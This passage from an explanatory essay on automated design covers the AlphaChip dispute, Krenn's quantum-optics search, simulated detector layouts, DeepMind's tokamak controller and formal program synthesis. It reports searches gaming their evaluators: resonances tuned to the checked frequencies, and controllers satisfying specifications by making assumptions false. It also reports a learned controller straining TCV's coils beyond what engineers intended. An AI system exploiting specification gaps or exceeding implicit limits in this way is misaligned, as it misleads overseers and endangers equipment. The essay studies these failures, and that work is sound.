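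Nature opened an investigation in September 2023 and published an addendum a year later. Cheng and colleagues describe the addendum as clarifying the paper's methods and results. Goldie and colleagues say it upheld their work and quote Nature as having found "little that actually needs correcting". In November 2024 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov renewed the criticism in Communications of the ACM. Goldie and colleagues accused him of failing to disclose that he had co-written the internal Google study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Other participants had interests too. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, an academic tool that the Nature paper claimed to beat, and Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design company that investors have valued at $4 billion.

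Nature has not retracted the AlphaChip paper, and Google continues to defend it. However, the best available tests on public designs do not support the claim that AlphaChip is better than older methods. These tests cannot show how it performs on Google's own chips.

### How well the proxy cost predicts the finished layout

Cheng and colleagues compared five ways of placing the macros in the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot. The timing shortfall in the table is the total time by which late signals miss their deadlines. Lower figures are better in every column.

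| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

The expert's layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing, while annealing had the reverse. This is an extreme case, since in the 7-nanometre version of the same processor, annealing beat AlphaChip on proxy cost, wire length and timing.

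For a more systematic check, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor, all with low proxy costs, and measured how closely the ranking by proxy cost matched the ranking on each final measure. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of layouts in the same order. For wire length, τ was 0.402, so the proxy cost ordered about 70 per cent of pairs correctly. For the delay of the slowest signal, τ was 0.051, so it ordered about 53 per cent correctly, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

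Goldie and colleagues called an earlier version of this check flawed. The evidence is also limited, because the 30 layouts came from a single design and covered a narrow range of costs. The proxy cost may still separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But a search that finds many decent layouts has to choose among them, and in this check the proxy cost was almost no help in predicting timing. A stronger search would lower the proxy cost further but might not produce a faster chip.

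### What outsiders needed to judge a layout

To settle these questions, Cheng and colleagues needed the circuit descriptions, the program, its pre-trained weights and the exact formula for its score, not just a picture of a layout. Google released code in 2022, but two essential parts, the proxy-cost calculation and the algorithm that positions the clusters, came only as compiled software that outsiders could run but not read. Cheng and colleagues worked out what these parts did and wrote open versions. They say that neither the code nor the data was fully available in November 2025, while Goldie and colleagues say the released code is enough to reproduce the method fully.

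The researchers also needed an evaluator that AlphaChip had not optimised against. They passed every layout through the same commercial software, which placed the cells, routed the wires and reported area, power and timing. Cadence, which makes the software, allowed them to publish their scripts. Google's public 7-nanometre design lacked the information this full process needs, so they could compare only proxy cost and estimated wire length for that design.

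A single run was not enough to show what to expect from AlphaChip, because it could succeed once and fail the next time on the same machine with the same settings. Across nine training runs on the layout of one small processor, all without pre-training, the proxy cost varied by only about 3 per cent, but the timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

### Why measurement settles more for a passive component

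Like the ST5 antenna, a passive radio component has no power supply and no stored state that could later change its behaviour. At ordinary signal levels it is also linear, so its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each. An engineer who knows its scattering parameters across a range of frequencies can therefore calculate its response to any signal in that range. A component with four ports has 16 parameters at each frequency, and an instrument can measure them all across the range. The engineer has to use frequency steps small enough to catch narrow resonances, and check how much the component varies between chips or with temperature.

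An amplifier is harder to test because it contains transistors, which need power and distort strong signals. It can also oscillate when connected to an unsuitable circuit. Engineers have to measure it at several power levels and under different conditions, even if the metal structures inside it are passive.

Measurement covers far less of a processor's possible behaviour. The BlackParrot processor has about 214,000 one-bit storage elements, so it has about 2²¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Engineers use software to check that the circuit follows its description and that signals arrive on time, then test the manufactured chip on a tiny sample of what it could do. OpenAI describes this combination in its work on chip design, where its model rewrote circuits for the company's Jalapeño chip and for AMD chips. The model used Synopsys software to verify that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour,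 and the Jalapeño changes later worked in the manufactured chip.

Such checks require a formal description of what the chip should do, which engineers do not always have at the start. Markov told Tom's Hardware, in *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, that designers sometimes specify a chip's power network only in ordinary language. He sees some of AI's biggest benefits in turning such informal descriptions into formal ones that a tool can use.

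The claim about AlphaChip was also harder to test because a layout can be superior only to another layout of the same chip, whereas a radio component can be checked against the response it is required to produce. Goldie and colleagues report that Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in one generation of its TPU processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. This is strong evidence that the layouts were good enough to use, but it cannot show that they were better than the alternatives. To compare layouts in silicon, Google would have had to manufacture the same chip with each one. Google did run a blind comparison of software results in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. Goldie and colleagues say that the tools' licences forbid public comparisons,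 so outsiders cannot check the result.

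## Optics experiments and fusion controllers found by search

In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in Vienna, wrote a program to design quantum-optics experiments, and it returned a design that he had thought impossible. He and his colleagues studied the design until they understood it, then applied the idea themselves. Several years later, researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to control the plasma in a Swiss fusion machine. The network succeeded by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The physicists who ran the machine feared that the strain would break the machine.

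### Krenn's toolbox and entanglement test

Krenn's program, Melvin, arranges standard optical parts to produce entangled photons. Measurements on entangled particles agree in ways that no separate description of each particle can explain. The dimension of the entanglement is the number of values that the particles can share. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Krenn compares the values to colours: in three-dimensional entanglement, the photons are both red, both green or both blue. In his experiments, the values were those of orbital angular momentum, a twist in the light wave that comes in whole-number amounts.

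*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the search, which used photons from two crystals that can each emit them in pairs. The toolbox contained mirrors, beam splitters, holograms that add twist, prisms that shift a wave's phase, and sorters that separate odd twists from even ones. Melvin placed these parts at random on six paths, which allowed roughly 10¹⁵ arrangements.

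The evaluator was a computer-algebra program that treated each part as a rule for rewriting the quantum state. For a beam splitter that joins paths a and b, the rule for a photon with twist ℓ in path a is

a[ℓ] → (b[ℓ] + i·a[−ℓ]) / √2

The photon is equally likely to cross to path b unchanged or to reflect with its twist reversed, and the i represents a phase shift. Applying the rules in order gives the final state.

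Krenn's specification was a test on that state. Detecting one of the four photons serves as a trigger and leaves three. Three numbers, called the Schmidt-rank vector, give the dimension of the entanglement between each photon and the other two. For example, the state

½(|0,0,0⟩ + |1,0,1⟩ + |2,1,0⟩ + |3,1,1⟩)

has the vector (4, 2, 2), because the first photon takes four values and the others take two each. Melvin kept a design only if every photon was entangled with the rest and the entanglement was as strong as possible for its dimensions. It then removed unnecessary parts and reported the result.

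In about 150 hours on a laptop, Melvin found 51 experiments that produced different kinds of entanglement. One was the first practical design for a state in which three photons share three values equally. Some designs used parts in odd ways. The toolbox had no filters for dimming a beam, so they used beam splitters and discarded half the light. In 50 of the 51 designs, one path from the crystals never mixed with the others. The physicists worked out that this excluded events in which both pairs of photons came from the same crystal.

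Melvin could also add a successful set-up to its toolbox and reuse it as a single part. Krenn and his colleagues tested this on a second task, which was to find devices that move a photon through a cycle of states and back to the first. Without reuse, a 250-hour run found a few cycles of four and six states but none of three or eight. With reuse, Melvin found three- and six-state cycles in 90 minutes on average, and four- and eight-state cycles in three and a half hours.

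### A design that seemed impossible

Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. Within a week, it found a ten-dimensional entangled state. He had assumed that it could reach at most nine dimensions, by combining the three values of one pair with the three values of the other.

After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique, unknown to him, from an early 1990s experiment by Leonard Mandel's group. Krenn had arrived at his limit of nine by assuming that each crystal would emit one pair. In the new design, either the first crystal emitted all four photons or the second did, and the paths made the photons appear to have passed through both. The two possibilities were in superposition, so the photons' origin became an extra property that could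 carry entanglement.

The limit of nine was Krenn's own belief and was not in the toolbox or the test. If he had added it to the specification to catch software errors, Melvin would have discarded the design.

No one had connected Mandel's technique with complex entanglement before. Once Krenn's group understood the connection, they extended it to many other cases by hand and published the idea in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity". Krenn says "none of the co-authors invented the theoretical idea of the paper".

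The same work led to a connection with graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Krenn's group counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found that they matched a known problem, in which a line joins every two of 2n points. The problem is to count the ways to divide the lines into groups that each pair off all the points. For instance, four points have six lines, which divide into three such groups in only one way.

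Physicists can now draw a quantum-optics experiment as a graph with coloured, weighted lines, answer a question about the graph, and translate the answer back into optics. Melvin's successor, Theseus, uses these graphs to replace random search with gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights to improve a design, according to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022). The same review credits Melvin with a dozen new experiments in several laboratories. Krenn adds that several groups have recently observed effects that the graph theory predicted. These successes show that the ideas hold outside the simulator, but not how many of the program's other designs would work in a laboratory.

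The designs were easier to understand because they were made of discrete parts. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) argues that people can often interpret the results of a search over such parts. A physicist can follow a photon through one of Melvin's designs part by part, using the same rules as the program. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) claims only that researchers learned new concepts from some of the surprising solutions.

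### Gravitational-wave detectors that nobody had drawn

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) applied the approach to much larger instruments. A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another. LIGO, an observatory in the United States, detects this by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. Engineers often use computers to tune the mirrors and laser power in such a detector, but people had always chosen the layout.

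Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million possible layouts. To avoid trying them one at a time, Krenn and his co-authors built a simulated grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so their program, Urania, could change the layout gradually by adjusting numbers. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 of these numbers. Urania ran 1,000 searches in parallel and used about 1.5 million processor-hours in total.

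If N(f) is the detector's noise divided by its response to a gravitational wave of frequency f, Urania in effect minimised

∫ log N(f) df + α × (damage penalty) + β × (bleaching penalty)

over the chosen range of frequencies. The damage penalty discouraged sending too much laser power through the optical parts, and the bleaching penalty discouraged sending too much to the light detectors. The constants α and β set the strength of each. Other limits, such as arms no longer than four kilometres, restricted the search directly.

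The physicists compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. They first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each target, so that a design could outperform Voyager only by having a better layout.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs found | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
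| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

The designs in the table add up to 59, although the paper gives the total as 50. The average gains can be much smaller than the largest. The best supernova design averages 1.6 times Voyager's sensitivity across its range, while the best design for neutron-star mergers averages 4.1 times. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect sources 4.1 times as far away, and so covers about 69 times the volume of space. All these gains are predictions from a simulator.

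The search also exploited gaps in its evaluator. Urania calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range. When the physicists used fewer, it produced designs with very narrow resonances at the frequencies being checked and poor sensitivity between them. A similar gap had let Layzell's amplifiers pass as oscillators during a two-millisecond sample.

Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the designs by hand and explained them in detail, and they found tricks that several other designs share. The supernova design contains a short cavity between two ten-gram mirrors. To learn what the cavity did, the physicists made every mirror in the simulator infinitely heavy, so that light could no longer push them. Comparing this with the original simulation showed that light pressure amplified the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The design for neutron-star mergers was the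 least intuitive of the three, and the physicists gave up half its sensitivity to get a simpler version. The complete collection is public, so other researchers can study the rest.

The physicists also found that their objective left out thermal noise, which comes from tiny random movements in the mirror coatings. Their main comparisons counted quantum noise and laser noise. When they calculated thermal noise for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities, where the beam is narrow and averages out less of the movement. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

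### Training the tokamak controller

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma away from its walls. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. Engineers normally design a separate feedback loop for each quantity they want to control, and changing the plasma's shape can require a lot of new work. The DeepMind team instead trained one neural network to command all 19 of the machine's control coils.

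The network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the desired shape, position and current of the plasma. It then sets a voltage for each coil, 10,000 times a second. It learned by trial and error in 5,000 copies of a simulator, usually over one to three days. It has 266,280 parameters, and an engineer can't look up what any single one does, as they could for a part in one of Melvin's designs.

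At each step the program compared the simulated plasma with its targets and converted each error into a quality score between 0 and 1. It then combined the scores into one reward. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the formula they used in follow-up work:

reward = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the score for one objective, wᵢ is its weight, and α determines how much the worst score matters. With two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is 0.6 if α is 0 and about 0.33 if α is −5. A quantity with no term in the sum cannot affect the reward.

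Degrave and colleagues wanted few such terms. They write that a good reward function is "minimally specified", which gives the search the most freedom. They set operating limits, such as a maximum coil current, by ending the simulation and giving a large penalty when the controller crossed a limit. They could also add constraints for known faults. TCV's power supplies sometimes stick at zero when a current reverses direction, so the team penalised currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage when reversing a current.

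The controllers worked on the real machine without further training. In one test the plasma's boundary was off by an average of 0.75 centimetres, within the goal of 2 centimetres. Another controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

### The coils that strained the machine

Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the work at DeepMind, described the first controller that worked on the machine on the TalkRL podcast. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the Swiss physicists had doubted a neural network could do. But it used coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller said a human engineer would have known not to use them that way. The physicists asked the team not to run the machine that way again because they feared it would eventually break.

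According to Dharna and colleagues, the team removed the coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it. The new version controlled the plasma without the strain. Riedmiller describes the new constraint as "Do not use the coils in that way". Neither account identifies the coils. The controllers that Degrave and colleagues published command all 19 coils, so it is unclear whether the team banned the coils entirely or only a particular use of them.

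The reward did not include the strain because it measured the plasma and the electrical state of the machine. The simulator, as Degrave and colleagues describe it, calculates currents, magnetic fields and the plasma's shape. It models the coils as electrical circuits, without their mass or mountings. A limit on current would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because the force on a coil also depends on the magnetic field around it. Riedmiller says the people who designed the controller could not have included the constraint because they did not know about it. The physicists who did know had never had to state it explicitly, because they designed the controllers themselves.

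Running the controller on the real machine did not correct the omission either. A discharge on TCV is a held-out test of whether the plasma behaves as it did in the simulator, and it works well for finding errors in the quantities people measure. For example, Tracey and colleagues changed the reward to require a more accurate plasma shape, which cut the simulated error from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres. On TCV, however, the new controller's error was 0.86 centimetres and the older one's was 0.70. Each controller had only one discharge, so changing conditions could explain the difference, but the measurements at least showed that the improvement had not carried over. The strain on the machine produced no such discrepancy. The plasma stayed stable, as the reward required, so the controller appeared to have succeeded.

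The Swiss physicists recognised the problem because they knew what each coil was for. Neither account explains exactly how they noticed, but they did not have to understand the network's parameters. TCV records the current in every control coil, and someone who knows the machine can tell from those records whether a coil is being used for a job it doesn't suit, while a machine-learning researcher could notice only that the plasma was stable.

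### Studying a surprise and noticing an omission

Krenn could easily notice the surprising result because it appeared in the number he was checking. He could also take as long as he liked to explain it, since an unexplained design on a computer does no harm. Physicists can likewise keep testing the detector designs in a simulator, and those that nobody understands today may teach someone something later. Riedmiller says that the tokamak controller's strange use of the coils also gave the physicists a new insight, but they had to study this behavior on a machine that it might have damaged.

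Studying a design further does not reliably reveal a missing constraint. Someone could work out exactly how the controller used the coils to steady the plasma and still not know that the supports were under strain. Unless someone who knows the machine is watching and willing to object, the first sign of the problem may be a broken part. The thermal noise in the detector designs was easier to catch because physicists already knew it was a common problem in such instruments and could calculate it.

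Adding a constraint is often simple once someone has identified it, as the retrained controller shows, but each one covers only the problem that prompted it. Degrave and colleagues recommend a separate protection system, such as a simple backup controller or an automatic cut-off, for tokamaks that cannot tolerate a sudden loss of the plasma. An engineer designing a cut-off for mechanical strain would first have to know that strain was dangerous and then find a way to measure it.

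Researchers are still developing neural-network controllers for TCV. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise control of the plasma's shape in experiments there, but leaves routine use to future work. The physicists caught the misuse of the coils during an experiment whose results they were examining closely. Once a controller is in routine use, they may have less reason to check how it keeps the plasma stable.

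## Program synthesis from a formal specification

When the specification is a logical formula and the design is a program, a tool can prove that the program is correct instead of relying on trials. The logician Alonzo Church posed the underlying problem for circuits in 1957 and presented it again to an international congress of mathematicians in 1962. Rabinovich and Fattal (2024), in *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time*, state it using a formula φ(I, O) that relates an endless sequence of inputs I to an endless sequence of outputs O. Church wanted a procedure that would take any such formula, determine whether some device F satisfies φ(I, F(I)) for every I, and build such a device if one exists.

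Some formulas are impossible to implement even though every input sequence has an acceptable output sequence. Suppose each output must equal the next input. Anyone who has the whole input sequence can work out the right outputs, but a device must produce each output before the next input arrives.

According to *The Church Problem for Countable Ordinals* (2008), Robert McNaughton was the first to see that the problem could be treated as a game. The environment picks an input, the device picks an output, and they continue forever. The device wins if the two sequences satisfy the formula, so a strategy that always wins is a design for the device. In 1969 Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved that a computer can always work out which side has a winning strategy and construct that strategy. Their result covers formulas in monadic second-order logic, which can refer to moments in time and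 to sets of moments. When the device can win, it needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the environment has the winning strategy, no device can guarantee that the formula is satisfied, and the strategy shows how to defeat any proposed device. Most later research kept to devices with finite memory, although *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out that Church did not explicitly impose this limit.

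### What a correctness proof covers

Researchers call designs produced this way "correct by construction". The proof covers every input, but it applies to a mathematical model of the program. If the proof assumes that x + 1 is always greater than x, for example, it would not hold for a running Java program, where adding 1 to the largest standard integer, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648. The proof also depends on the software that checks it being correct, and it covers only what the formula states.

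The proof also cannot establish that the formula matches the intent, whether an engineer or a language model wrote the formula. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe two ways to get a formula wrong. If it demands too much, no design can satisfy it, and the tool reports this. The tool gives no such warning when the formula demands too little, and returns a design without any sign that a requirement is missing. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if every design that satisfies it does what the user intended. They add that nobody can define completeness formally, because it depends on what the user had in mind.

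### Finding the maximum of two integers

Many synthesisers guess a program and then check it. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes step by step, a generator proposes a candidate and a verifier searches for an input on which the candidate violates the specification. The verifier is usually an automatic solver that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. If it proves that no such input exists, the tool returns the candidate. If it finds one, the tool adds that input to a list, and the generator's next candidate must be correct on every input in the list. Each failed candidate therefore gives the search a specific case to handle, whereas a search guided by a score gets only a measure of how good the candidate was.

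A standard exercise is to find a function f that returns the larger of two integers. The specification has three clauses:

- f(x, y) ≥ x
- f(x, y) ≥ y
- f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y

The user also supplies a grammar, which lists the parts a program may contain. In this example, the parts are x, y, 0, 1, addition, comparisons and "if … then … else".

Suppose the generator first proposes the program "x". The verifier returns the input (0, 1), where the program gives 0 although y is 1. The generator tries "y", which is right at (0, 1) but gives 0 at (1, 0). It then proposes "if x ≥ y then x else y". When x is at least y, this program returns x, which satisfies all three clauses. Otherwise it returns y, which is larger than x and also satisfies them. The verifier finds no counterexample, so the search ends.

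A real search could take longer, because the programs "1" and "x + y" also give the right answer at both (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each of the four wrong programs below fails at just one of the four inputs.

| Program | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (wrong) |
| if x ≥ y then x else y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

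*Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) uses the same four inputs to prove that a more restricted grammar contains no solution. If the grammar allows only sums of x, y, 0 and 1, every program has the form a + bx + cy, where a, b and c are whole numbers. A correct answer at (0, 0) requires a = 0, one at (0, 1) then requires c = 1, and one at (1, 0) requires b = 1. The only program left is x + y, which fails at (1, 1). Without such a proof, a tool could keep proposing longer sums forever.

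Without the third clause, f only has to be at least as large as x and y. The program |x| + |y| also passes, since |x| is never less than x and adding |y| cannot reduce it. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8. A tool whose grammar included absolute values might well return this program. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that counterexample-guided methods consider candidates of increasing size and so tend to return the simplest. If each variable and operation counts as one symbol, |x| + |y| has five symbols and the correct program has six.

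The proof for |x| + |y| is valid, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake. Anyone who read the program would see the mistake. A user who couldn't read it could run it on 3 and 5 and notice that it returns 8 instead of 5. The choice of test matters, though, because the faulty program returns the correct maximum at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

### Choosing among programs that fit a few examples

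Few spreadsheet users could write even three clauses of logic. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied online help forums and found that people usually explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user needed to extract phone numbers from rows of untidy text. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, but failed on the second row. The next program found the first hyphen and took the characters around it, but failed on the third row. Finally the expert searched for the pattern ???-???-????, where each question mark could be any character. The user ran this on her spreadsheet, liked the results and closed the thread.

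Gulwani points out that other programs would have given her the same results. The question marks could have matched only digits, or the first three could have matched only 865, the area code in all her examples. She could not use her own data to tell these programs apart, but the last one would fail as soon as she added a number from another area.

Gulwani designed Excel's FlashFill to replace the forum expert. It finds the ways to produce each piece of the example output, by copying part of the input or inserting fixed text. It stores the options for each piece separately because the number of combinations is enormous. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wanted to put "Mr." before each name and gave the example "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". FlashFill found more than 1,000 ways to get the "r" in "Mr." from the name and more than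 10,000 ways to extract "Roger", which made over ten million programs. One that copies the last letter of the name would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon".

FlashFill therefore ranks the programs and runs the top one. No simple rule ranks them correctly for every task. Treating single letters as fixed text works when the output contains "Mr.", but it fails when a user wants "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", because the next name may not begin with M. Singh and Gulwani trained a ranking on tasks with known answers, so that at least one correct program would rank above all the incorrect ones. They tested it on more than 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel team. It needed an average of 1.48 examples per task, compared with 4.17 for an earlier ranking that favoured simple programs. One example was enough for 74 per cent of the tasks.

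In the other 26 per cent, the user had to notice a wrong result and supply another example. The error can be subtle: in Singh and Gulwani's example, a program that extracts the third word of an address correctly returns "Cambridge" for one row but shortens "Los Angeles" to "Los" in the next. FlashFill's users normally look for such errors in the results, not in the program. *CLX* (2018) describes a support worker who has to recheck the whole column after every new example, because FlashFill updates all the results.

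The CLX system reduces this work by grouping the data by format, so the user checks a short list of formats instead of thousands of rows. However, a phone number with the right format and the wrong digits would pass this check. Gulwani's prototype can also find rows for which the remaining programs might produce different outputs and prompt the user for the correct one. This resolves ambiguities in the user's existing rows, but new data may contain others.

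### Controllers that run indefinitely

FlashFill transforms a column and stops, but a controller must keep responding to its surroundings. Building one from a specification of its behaviour over time is called reactive synthesis. Engineers often write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give the example of an arbiter, which controls two processes' access to a shared resource. If r₁ and r₂ are the processes' requests, and g₁ and g₂ are the arbiter's grants, the specification might be:

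- always (not g₁ or not g₂)
- always (if r₁, then eventually g₁)
- always (if r₂, then eventually g₂)

A tool could return an arbiter that grants requests as they arrive and gives the first process priority when both request access at once. It could also return one that keeps granting access to each process in turn, regardless of requests, because the specification does not forbid unnecessary grants.

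Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest excluding the second design by replacing "if" with "if and only if", so that each process makes a request exactly when it will eventually get a grant. Taken literally, this makes the specification impossible to implement. Whenever the first process is not making a request, the new clause forbids the arbiter from ever granting it access again, even if it makes a request a second later. A synthesis tool would report the problem. A formula closer to the intent would forbid grants before the first request and between each grant and the next request.

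The design that a synthesis tool returns is harder to read than the specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah show a hand-written arbiter that uses one short "if" statement for each process, whereas the synthesis tool Acacia+ produced a program with four states for two processes and 15 for three. Limiting the size of the design can help. For one component of a controller for AMBA, a standard for connecting parts of a chip, Acacia+ produced a design with 14 states and 61 loops. A method that limits both states and loops found a design with seven states and seven loops.

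Another aid is a skeleton, a version of the design that marks each output as required to be on, required to be off, or open. The arbiter's skeleton shows priority for the first process as open, so the user learns that the tool made this decision and can add a requirement if the choice was wrong.

### The cost of synthesis from temporal logic

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL) takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The time can grow like 2 raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is about four billion when n is 5 and about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. The difficulty is in the problem itself, so no algorithm can avoid this growth for all formulas.

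Many engineers therefore use a restricted part of LTL called generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), which *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) credits to Piterman and colleagues. The user lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must provide. Both lists can contain safety conditions, which constrain individual steps, and liveness conditions, which require something to keep happening forever. The controller has to satisfy

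assumptions → guarantees

in every possible run. Solving the game takes time proportional to the square of its size, as Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) note in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*. The game itself can still be large, because each additional on–off signal can double the number of states.

### Controllers that make their assumptions false

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification without providing the guarantees, by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

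Their technical example is a system that must grant every request at the next step. The specification assumes that requests will keep coming forever and that the environment will wait for a grant before making another request. If the system never grants anything, then after the first request the environment can only stop making requests or make another without a grant. Either choice breaks an assumption, so a system that does nothing satisfies the specification.

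Majumdar and colleagues found the same fault in the output of slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. They described a maze with two rows of three cells and walls between the rows except in the middle column. A robot had to keep visiting the upper-left and lower-right corners. A second robot shared the maze, and the specification assumed that it would keep visiting the lower-left and upper-right corners. Without this assumption, the second robot could park in the middle and block the way forever.

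The sensible strategy is for the first robot to wait while the second crosses, then cross. The strategy that slugs returned waits for the second robot to reach the upper row, then sends the first robot to the lower-left corner and keeps it there. The second robot can then no longer visit that corner, which violates the assumption, so the first robot never has to reach the upper-left corner. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first parks in the middle passage, permanently blocking it.

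Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools "regularly" produce designs like this. The maze is small enough that a person can see the trick by following a drawing of the strategy. If a controller is too large to follow, checking it against the original formula would not reveal the trick, but an engineer could simulate it alongside a well-behaved environment and see that the robot stops moving.

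### Proposed repairs

GR(1) synthesis already blocks some of these tricks. A controller must obey its safety guarantees for as long as the environment obeys its safety assumptions, so it cannot break a guarantee now even if the environment will have to break an assumption later. According to Bloem and colleagues, this rules out withholding grants in their first example, where each grant is due at the next step. But if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, a controller that withholds it never breaks the guarantee at any step, so the trick still works.

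Designers can also require assumptions that the environment can meet no matter what the controller does. A tool can check this by swapping the two sides of the game. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. The maze would fail it, because either robot can always get in the other's way.

A third approach is to synthesise the controller and its environment together. But if the two cooperate fully, the controller may work only with the exact partner the tool designed for it. Assume-guarantee synthesis, by Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger, requires each part to work with any partner that meets the partner's own specification. Sometimes no such pair exists, even though two particular designs would work together.

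Majumdar and colleagues keep the original specification and add a requirement called non-conflictingness: at every point in a run, the controller must leave the environment some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. With this requirement, their tool returned the sensible strategy for the maze, and its running time still grows with the square of the game's size. A user could not have fixed the problem by adding another LTL clause, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and this requirement depends on which other runs were possible. The researchers therefore had to change the synthesis algorithm. The controller may still make it hard for the environment to satisfy its assumptions.

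None of this helps when an assumption fails for reasons outside the controller's influence. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification allows the system to serve none of them. One remedy is to rank outcomes so that the tool prefers a controller that still provides the guarantees after an assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues want a controller to be correct, to provide its guarantees even when an assumption fails, to keep trying when success is uncertain, and to cooperate with its environment. They found that every approach they reviewed fell short on at least one of these goals.

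Someone also has to check that the assumptions are true. If an outside signal can block the arbiter's shared resource indefinitely, no arbiter can guarantee an answer to every request. The tool then produces a counterstrategy, which shows how the environment could make any design fail. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) presents an algorithm that uses the counterstrategy to suggest new assumptions. For the arbiter, it is enough to assume that the resource always becomes available again. Kress-Gazit and Torfah caution that this may not be realistic, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* warns that people may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, not because they describe the environment. An engineer can read the one-line assumption even when the controller is unreadable,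 but only someone who knows the hardware can say whether it is true.

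## Machine-verified code and whether its specification matches intent

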